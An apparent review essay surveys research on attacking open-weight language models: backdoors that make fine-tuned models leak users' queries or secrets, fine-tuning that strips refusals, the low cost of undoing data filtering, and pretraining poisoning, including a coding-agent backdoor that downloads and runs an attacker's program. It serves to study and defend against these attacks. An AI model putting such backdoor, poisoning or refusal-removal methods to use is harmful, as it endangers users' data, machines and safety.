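Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, recovered text the attacker had never seen, using only ordinary queries to the fine-tuned model. Their attack depends on a setting in the user's fine-tuning software. Each training example contains a query and the desired answer, and the software may compute the loss on both:

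$$-\sum_{t \in \text{query}} \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $t$ given the tokens before it. A developer who wants better answers needs only the second sum. The first trains the model to predict users' queries, so the model gradually memorises them. Zhang and colleagues report that several training frameworks include both sums by default, among them version 0.15.1 of Hugging Face's TRL library, which they used for their experiments.

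Someone using a chat service can't easily extract these memorised queries, because the model generates the assistant's side of the conversation and the queries are on the user's side. The backdoor makes the model repeat them in its replies. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it on a special instruction that names a word. The model learns to respond with a real query from the attacker's own training data that starts with that word, or to say that it has seen none. After someone else fine-tunes the model, the same instruction produces queries from the new data.

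To check this explanation, the researchers compared the model's next-word probabilities after the instruction with those it had learned for users' queries. For queries starting with "Please", the KL divergence between the two was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it, so the backdoor made the model's answers follow the pattern of users' private queries much more closely.

Zhang and colleagues describe the attacker as the model's original provider, but an attacker who republishes someone else's model could do the same. The experiments started with public Qwen and Llama checkpoints, 5,000 public training examples and about 4,800 backdoor examples built largely from them. The researchers then fine-tuned the altered models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, on either 5,000 general instructions from Dolly or 5,000 examples from a finance dataset. Almost none of the queries in these fine-tuning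 sets appeared in the attacker's data.

The attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the private queries word for word without knowing how they began. The figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries started with each. The backdoor did not clearly reduce ordinary performance, since scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within one percentage point of those for models without the backdoor.

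In the more realistic setting, the attack could require 600,000 answers from the model, because the researchers generated 2,000 for each opening word they kept and tried up to 300 words. The hospital could notice that many if it monitors use. With 15,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack recovered 39.6% of the Dolly queries, compared with 5.0% for a model without the backdoor. The attacker must also separate real queries from plausible ones the model invented. Answers that repeat are more likely to be real, but they may still be invented.

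The attack also recovers more when the user trains on the data more times. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by how much of its opening matched a real query, with 100 for an exact copy, and recorded the best of ten answers. In a test of different training lengths, the average score was 22.9 after one pass through the data and 82.1 after five. A model without the backdoor scored 27.4 after five passes, so the attack seems to add little until the user has trained on the data several times. In the main experiment, LoRA gave almost no protection, with a score of 63.1 compared with 63.5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

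Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, argue that this approach misses some of the most valuable data. They planted random strings, such as passwords for online services, in the training data. The strings made up about 0.37% of the tokens, and Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of them. Such strings are rare, so a model has little chance to memorise them, and they have no predictable opening that an attacker could use as a prompt. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because an answer counted as a success only if it included a correct check code, which Li, Zhou and colleagues' own attack adds.

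Their attack recovered over 98% of the secrets in its main tests, with at most a 3% relative loss on the user's task. But the attacker has to supply code as well as altered weights. The victim runs this code to load the model, and during fine-tuning it looks for secrets and makes the model memorise them. The results therefore show what malicious model code can do, and don't show that altering the weights alone is a stronger attack than previously thought.

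### Defences and their costs

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible finished models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

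A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. If we ignore $\delta$, which is normally tiny, $\varepsilon = 1$ means that adding one patient's letter can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is about 3,000 times.

DP-SGD, the usual method for differentially private training, caps the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. This makes it difficult for a neuron to store an exact copy of one example. The privacy guarantee assumes an attacker who sees every step, so some developers accept a large $\varepsilon$ because they expect real leakage to be far below the guaranteed limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that altered weights can remove much of this margin. In a small image classifier designed to reveal whether one record was in the training data, they estimated leakage at 64% to 73% of the guaranteed $\varepsilon$,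 even for an attacker who could only query the final model.

DP-SGD stopped the extraction of queries in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it also stopped most of the learning. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 14.0% of maths problems after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% after DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 4$, while the extraction score fell from 83.0 to 3.0. Even with $\varepsilon = 100$, which provides almost no privacy guarantee, the model solved only 4.6% and the extraction score was 4.2. DP-SGD also took about 1.5 times as much memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning. Since these models barely learned the task, the test can't show whether a better-tuned version of DP-SGD could protect the queries and still produce a useful model.

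Li, Zhou and colleagues found a smaller but still serious drawback. With $\varepsilon = 4$, their attack recovered nothing, but on tasks that required new abilities, the user lost over half the benefit of fine-tuning. Malicious code could also switch the protection off, so the user can safely rely on DP-SGD only if they trust the code that runs during training.

Masking the queries, which means leaving the first sum out of the loss, is a much easier defence against the extraction attack. It reduced the extraction score for the Qwen model from 63.5 to 14.3, below the 27.4 for a model without the backdoor. The experiment did not measure how masking affected the quality of the model's answers. Masking also protects only the queries. It covers the hospital's letters if the model is trained to sort them, but not if the model is trained to write them, because the letters are then the answers, which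 the model still has to learn from. Masking also would not stop the neurons that store examples. Feng and Tramèr computed the loss for their BERT models only on the category labels, yet the neurons stored whole questions.

Starting from a trusted checkpoint avoids all three attacks if the original developer is honest. Wen and colleagues recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. A user can detect an altered copy with almost no effort by comparing the download's checksum with the one the developer published. Refusing to run custom code from an untrusted source would also block Li, Zhou and colleagues' attack, but it would limit the choice of models. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required such code.

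A fine-tuned model can expose private data even if nobody tampered with the original weights. In Wen and colleagues' medical test, the attacker could identify 56% of the planted patient records without any tampering.

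## What can an attacker do without persuading anyone to install an altered model?

Most of the attacks described so far need a victim who runs an altered copy of the model, so users can defeat them by comparing their download with the developer's published checksum. That check doesn't stop an attacker who alters the model for their own use, or one who studies the official checkpoint to find inputs that fool systems other people have built from it.

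### Removing refusals

What an attacker can do with a model in private depends mainly on whether it already has the ability they want. Safety training mostly teaches a model to decline certain requests, and what the model learned in pre-training stays in the weights. Undoing safety training is cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can at most make this more expensive.

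One recent attempt to do so is PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). During safety training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, records the total change to the weights, $\delta$, and then minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is low if the model gives safe answers to harmful requests. Attackers who build dormant backdoors train for bad behaviour at the weights a user will end up with. PATCHER uses the same idea in reverse, training for good behaviour at the weights an attacker will end up with.

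How well PATCHER worked depended on the attacker's data. The main tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three public sets of harmful examples. After fine-tuning on one set, a model with ordinary safety training complied with 56.0% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the PATCHER model with 18.2%. After fine-tuning on another set, the figures were 76.1% and 71.4%, so the defence barely helped. The paper's headline reductions of 53% to 68% all come from the first set. On that set, the three earlier defences in the comparison did worse than ordinary safety training, with compliance rates of 57% to 91%.

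### Knowledge the model never had

If a developer keeps a subject out of the pre-training data, the model has no knowledge of it for fine-tuning to restore, so the attacker has to teach it the subject. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The researchers withheld text related to biological threats and measured the effect with questions about harmless knowledge in the same area.

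The filter had two stages. The first caught any document that contained at least two terms from a list, and the second used a small classifier to decide whether each caught document was about the withheld subject. The first stage cleared about 92% of documents, so the classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, the classifier wasn't used for the two main filtered models, and every document the list had caught was removed from their data, 8.4% of the total. The two models differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, when the classifier could return documents to one model's data but not the other's. Neither model scored noticeably worse on unrelated subjects.

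A model can beat chance on the public multiple-choice test without knowing the material, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore added stricter tests, including one in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens about the withheld subject. *Deep Ignorance* describes the filtered models as resistant up to that point, and says they resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pre-training. The difference was clearest when the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of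 harmful material, but the filtered models still lacked the withheld knowledge afterwards.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) read the same experiment less favourably in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They treat 305 million tokens as roughly the amount needed to restore what the filter removed, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the run takes about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 0.06% of the model's pre-training compute. On either reading, the experiment tested an attacker who spends $50, so it provides very little evidence about one who spends $5,000.

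An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

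This limit may matter less than it seems. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can extract an answer from an abstract it is given, but not that it can combine material from many papers as well as a model trained on the subject. *Deep Ignorance* also notes that someone who can find the right document for the model could read it themselves.

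### What it costs to teach the missing subject

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated the cost of the attack in more detail. They trained protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For one set of models, they filtered viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models, mainly because larger unfiltered models learned more about viruses. It left performance on other proteins almost unchanged.

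Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations. To convert this to money, Maiwald and colleagues assumed that an H100, a common data-centre chip, runs at 34% of its maximum speed and rents for $4 an hour. That is about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so the upper estimate is

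$$\frac{24 \times 10^{18}}{3.4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 71{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 20 \text{ hours}$$

or just under $80. The cost rose with model size. A model with 650 million parameters needed at most 4.6 exaFLOPs on the same measure, so for a much larger model, the cost could become a real obstacle.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make a filtered model harder to teach. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the documents with the most medical content from the pre-training text, up to a fifth of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents, which trained it to predict medical text badly.

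They measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The score is a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{tokens needed after filtering and suppression}}{\text{tokens needed after filtering alone}}$$

For models with 113 million parameters, the ratio was about 3. For models with 1.03 billion, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million, a ratio of 20.36. Using a method called RMU to suppress the subject after pre-training gave a ratio of only 1.47 at this size.

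A ratio of 20 sounds like strong protection until we work out the cost. Teaching the suppressed model takes

$$6 \times (1.03 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.09 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{16}$$

operations. At the speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, that is 38 seconds of processor time, or about four cents. With filtering alone, the cost is about 0.2 cents. The attacker in these tests used the best training settings for each model, and the search for those settings would cost more than the final run, but probably still not much.

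In the table, the first two prices come from Maiwald and colleagues, and the other two are worked out as above.

| What the developer did | Model size | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pre-training tokens | Processor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered biology text (*Deep Ignorance*) | 6.9 billion | 305 million or more | 0.06% or more | $50 or more |
| Filtered viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | up to 1.4 billion | up to 0.4% | $47 to $79 |
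| Filtered medical text (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 0.2 cents |
| Filtered and suppressed medical text (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 4 cents |

The biology filter resisted about 3,000 times as many tokens as the medical one, although both mainly removed documents on one subject. This is probably partly because Glarou and Jaggi's small models trained on only about 20 billion tokens, so even the unfiltered one knew little medicine and was easy to match. The goal was also easier, since a model may learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer medical questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest model to 0.08% of its pre-training tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone, so the ratio of 20 may understate the protection.

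Every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested failed within the attack budget, and they acknowledge that the budgets were small. If matching an unfiltered model always took 0.010% of the pre-training tokens, an attacker would need 1.5 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. That would take about 59 hours on one H100 and cost $235. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the percentage would stay the same for such a model, which was trained on almost 100 times as many tokens per parameter as theirs.

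None of these prices include finding the text, which may be the harder part. Maiwald and colleagues left it out because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. They also found that training a model on some virus families did little to improve its predictions for families the developer had withheld. If that holds more widely, restricting access to the most sensitive data would protect an open model better than making fine-tuning more expensive, because an attacker couldn't make up for the missing data with more computing power.

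According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering works for whole fields of science but much less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for narrow scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering can remove the ability to attack computer systems without also removing the ability to defend them, because the two draw on much of the same knowledge.

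AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the protein study, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason that releasing weights is safe. On this evidence, filtering alone is a weak reason, at least for models of a few billion parameters whose filtered-out data is public.

### Developers' own worst-case tests

A developer can estimate what private-use attackers will achieve by attacking the model before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills, data on the dangerous subject and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

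The OpenAI team removed nearly all of the model's refusals without lowering its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The resulting model was weaker overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model from the same year. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that its safety advisory group reached the same judgement about the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

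Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with other open models and found at most a small increase in biological capability. They did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so the real difference was probably smaller. This is good evidence that the release added little risk at the time. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous open models are in general, because the other models might all be more capable after the same fine-tuning.

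Wallace and colleagues found little sign that reducing the biology data had worked. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut this way. The team suggests that an attacker may therefore gain little by adding more biology text. A simpler explanation is that half of a large dataset is still enough to learn from. *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its filter could find, so the two results don't conflict.

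METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI adopted nine of its 17 recommendations. METR considers five of its six most urgent points settled. The sixth asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to them. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

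METR was also not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. One of its examples is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Everyone else could then download them without paying for the training, so the cost of an attack protects the public only until someone who can afford it publishes the result.

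In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, checks by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study of the model's worst-case abilities. It concludes that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the tests included versions with refusals suppressed, and advises users to put other safeguards around the model instead of relying on refusals.

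Inkling's size offers some protection. At full precision, it needs at least 16 H200 chips just to run, which would cost at least $80 an hour at the $5 per chip that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A compressed version needs less than a third of the memory, but still far more than a home computer has.

Both companies asked mainly whether their model was more dangerous than the open models people could already download. This is a sensible test for a single release, but it can miss risk that builds up over several. If ten releases in a row each go slightly beyond the last, all ten may pass, although the tenth is much more dangerous than the models available before the first. Thinking Machines accepts that a finding of no added risk is important but insufficient. OpenAI's fixed threshold would in principle catch a gradual rise, but outsiders can't tell how well while the criteria stay private.

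### Fooling models built from the same checkpoint

An attacker can also use public weights against other people without altering a model. Suppose a hospital downloads an official image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and fine-tunes it with a classification head to sort scans. The hospital keeps the classifier private. The attacker has never seen the classifier, but has the original encoder and can use it as a stand-in for the classifier.

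The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that moves the encoder's output as far as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x) \rVert \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $E$ is the public encoder, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough that a person wouldn't notice the change. The hospital's categories, data and head don't appear in the formula, so the attacker needs none of them. Some versions of the attack find a single pattern that works on many pictures.

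Such small changes can have a large effect because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose that raising any one of them by a small amount changes some output of the encoder, up or down, by 0.001 times that amount. If the attacker shifts every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the output, the changes add up to

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 1.5$$

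If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel, leaving a typical effect of about 0.004. Anyone with the weights can calculate the right directions.

The attack carries over to the hospital's classifier because fine-tuning usually leaves much of the encoder's behaviour intact. Suppose the encoder gives a picture the vector $(1.0, 0.2)$, and the head subtracts the second number from the first and outputs "healthy" if the result is above zero. The score is 0.8. On the public encoder, the attacker's change moves the vector by $(-0.6, 0.6)$, which would make the score −0.4. If fine-tuning has weakened the effect to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, the score is −0.2 and the output is still wrong. If fine-tuning has halved the effect, the score is 0.2 and the attack fails.

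This attacker, like one who ties a trigger to a fixed vector, usually can't choose which wrong label the model outputs. They must also know or guess which encoder the hospital started from, and be able to submit a picture. But they don't have to tamper with any file, so the hospital can still be vulnerable even if it does everything right when it downloads the model.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, cite two earlier methods, PAP and AdvEncoder, that create such pictures without access to the pre-training or downstream data. They also report results for Gen-AF, a defence that fine-tunes the classifier on adversarially altered pictures. It raised accuracy on altered pictures from 35.58% to 62.28%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 81.99% to 68.69%. A user who is rarely attacked would therefore lose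 more accuracy than they gained.

Attacks prepared on a public language model likewise tend to work on models that others have fine-tuned from it, as Tan, Wen and colleagues found in *One Leak Away* (2025).

Lei and colleagues tried to avoid Gen-AF's trade-off by running three encoders side by side. The user trains two public encoders to withstand altered pictures, and trains a third locally on ordinary pictures only. Neural networks tend to be more confident about inputs that resemble their training data, so the system gives more weight to the more confident encoders. Low confidence from the third encoder can also be a warning that someone has altered the picture.

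They tested the defence with encoders from 11 pre-training methods, on six datasets. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, average accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed almost the same on two of the datasets and rose by 10 to 28 percentage points on the other four. The large gains probably come from the third encoder, which was trained on the user's own kind of picture, and are weak evidence of resistance to attack. In one case, accuracy fell by 3.8 points, so the title's "zero-sacrifice" holds for the averages but not for every encoder. Accuracy on altered pictures improved by up to about 73%.

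The third encoder's weights are not public, so the attacker also lacks a complete stand-in for the user's system. But the user has to train that encoder and run three models on every picture, losing part of the saving that made the public checkpoint attractive.

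## What can an attacker do by poisoning the pre-training data instead?

An attacker who poisons pre-training data writes documents that a web crawler may collect, for instance in public comment sections, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines. If the attack works, the official checkpoint contains the backdoor. A hospital can use a checksum to confirm that its copy is the file the developer released, but not to find out whether the developer trained the model on poisoned text.

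The poisoner controls a few documents among billions and has to guess everything else, including the model's architecture and its chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply). They can't choose when their documents appear during training, and they have no influence over post-training, the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or agent. They can test the model only after its release, when it is too late to change the documents.

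### Which payloads survive alignment

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested what such an attacker could achieve by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. The poisoned documents imitated chats, using the chat templates of five existing models but not the template the researchers used later. After pre-training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers, then used DPO to train them to prefer the better of two answers.

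They tried four payloads, each in separate models.

| Payload | Needs a trigger? | Result after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Replying with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of replies were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, including any private text in it | Yes | The larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
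| Favouring one product, or one false fact, over another | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a second language model finds the text hard to predict. If that model assigns probability $p_t$ to the token at position $t$ in a reply of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t\right)$$

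A reply in which every token had a probability of 1% would have a perplexity of 100, the study's threshold. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' replies were as predictable as those of clean models.

The third payload failed because the models never properly learned it, not because alignment removed it. Even before safety training, they couldn't reliably answer a harmful request coherently, and the trigger often made them ramble. The researchers suggest that this payload needs more poisoned data, or a more capable model than training on 100 billion tokens can produce.

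The gibberish attack needed much less poisoned data. It still survived alignment when the researchers cut the poisoned share to 0.001%, or one million tokens, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. But every model in the study was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker has to poison a certain share of the data or a certain number of tokens.

### 250 documents

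In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data or on the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much, and ran every configuration three times, which made 72 models.

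The payload was gibberish again. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100. Anthropic's researchers ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and Anthropic published the growth curves. At the end of training with 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest. An increase of 50 already degrades the text noticeably. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes.

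The share of poisoned data did not determine how strong the backdoor was. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share of the largest model's, but the smallest model had the weakest backdoor of the four.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and 100 documents would contain about 168,000. In the earlier study, one million poisoned tokens clearly worked and 100,000 did not. The two studies agree fairly well on how much text a gibberish backdoor takes, although they used different models and documents, and only the earlier one measured success after alignment.

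### Share or count

A plausible reason extra clean text makes so little difference is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so the model learns almost nothing from them about what should follow it. Training on them can still disturb the backdoor by changing weights it depends on.

Larger models may also need fewer examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models usually learn poisoned behaviour faster during fine-tuning, although the Gemma 2 family probably does the opposite. Faster learning could offset larger models' extra clean training data. It can't be the whole explanation, because roughly the same number of documents also worked on the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models when only the amount of clean text changed.

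Share does matter if the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corrupted text and measured the relative increase $\Delta$ in their perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Suppose $a$ is 1.5. If the developer doubles the corpus and the attacker adds nothing, $\varepsilon$ halves and the damage falls by a factor of about 2.8. This kind of damage affects predictions that clean text also teaches, so more clean text can repair it. A backdoor with a rare trigger has much less competition.

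Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Success passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples in total (5% to 9% poisoned) or 100,000 (less than 0.1% poisoned).

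The number of poisoned examples needed was not perfectly constant. In a formula they fitted to the fine-tuning results, it grows roughly as $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 would raise it by about a quarter. They caution that other formulas would fit the same results. The developer's settings had a larger effect. The German backdoor needed between 20 and 90 examples, depending on the learning rate.

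The payload matters even more. *SilentCall*, the study of coding agents that secretly upload data, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. No backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. It showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data, so the outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The attacker needed about ten times as many as for switching language. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with the same data and different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

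Clean examples did keep the backdoor hidden in that study. Of the working backdoors, 31 of 36 fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests when the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. This is hardly a concern for an attacker who poisons pre-training data, because clean documents always vastly outnumber the poisoned ones.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned data can even create a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned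 Michael, and never otherwise. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all were.

Their explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so those lists alone don't show whether the German goes with the name or the task. The ordinary lists include the task without the name, which shows that the name makes the difference. The result therefore depends on what the clean data contains, which neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples captures. But Clarke and colleagues also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary, and that unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect. Most of a web corpus has little in common with any one attacker's documents, so the effect may well be weaker in pre-training, which they did not test.

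### What later clean training does

A count of poisoned documents also doesn't account for the data the model is trained on afterwards. Souly and colleagues tested this by resuming the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean text only. The attack success rate fell slowly from near 100% for all the backdoors, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been spread through the training batches.

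The Llama fine-tuning experiments began with all the poisoned examples, followed by clean ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, however much poison the model had seen. The finding that clean data barely matters therefore applies when the poison is scattered through training. Clean data added later may still gradually remove a backdoor.

They also simulated alignment by training the models on German questions with English answers. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. The test favoured the defender, because the examples trained the models directly against the payload, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to target. It is also weak evidence about the gibberish backdoors in the 72 models, which the researchers did not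 put through realistic post-training. The best evidence that gibberish backdoors survive post-training is still the earlier study, which used at least a million poisoned tokens.

### A harmful command in a coding agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous payload. The poisoned agent issues a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. The attacker can replace the program at any time, so one memorised command gives them lasting control over what the agent runs.

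The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through typed commands. They fine-tuned it on about 150,000 examples, then used preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

One trigger was a rare string of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any ordinary file path containing the name "anthropic", which could already appear on the machines of a company the attacker wants to reach. The table gives results after all post-training, for the most effective type of poisoned document. In the first two columns of figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

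| Trigger and model | At least once in 32 tries | Range over three training runs | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7B | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text, 4B | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

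The attack success rates for other backdoors are mostly for a single try, so the figure to compare with them is 50.9%, not 92.7%. Hu and colleagues prefer 32 tries because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but extra tries don't help equally on every prompt. If the rare string had worked 1.8% of the time on each prompt independently, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would have been

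$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes came mostly from a small group of prompts, and repeating the others rarely helped.

With the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded on 24% to 84% of prompts across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models, which differed only in random seed. An attacker who can't test the developer's trained model therefore would not know how well the poisoning had worked, even after rehearsing on an identical model.

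The attack was more successful on larger models for both triggers. It is unknown whether this trend continues, because the largest model had only 4 billion parameters and all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text. Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

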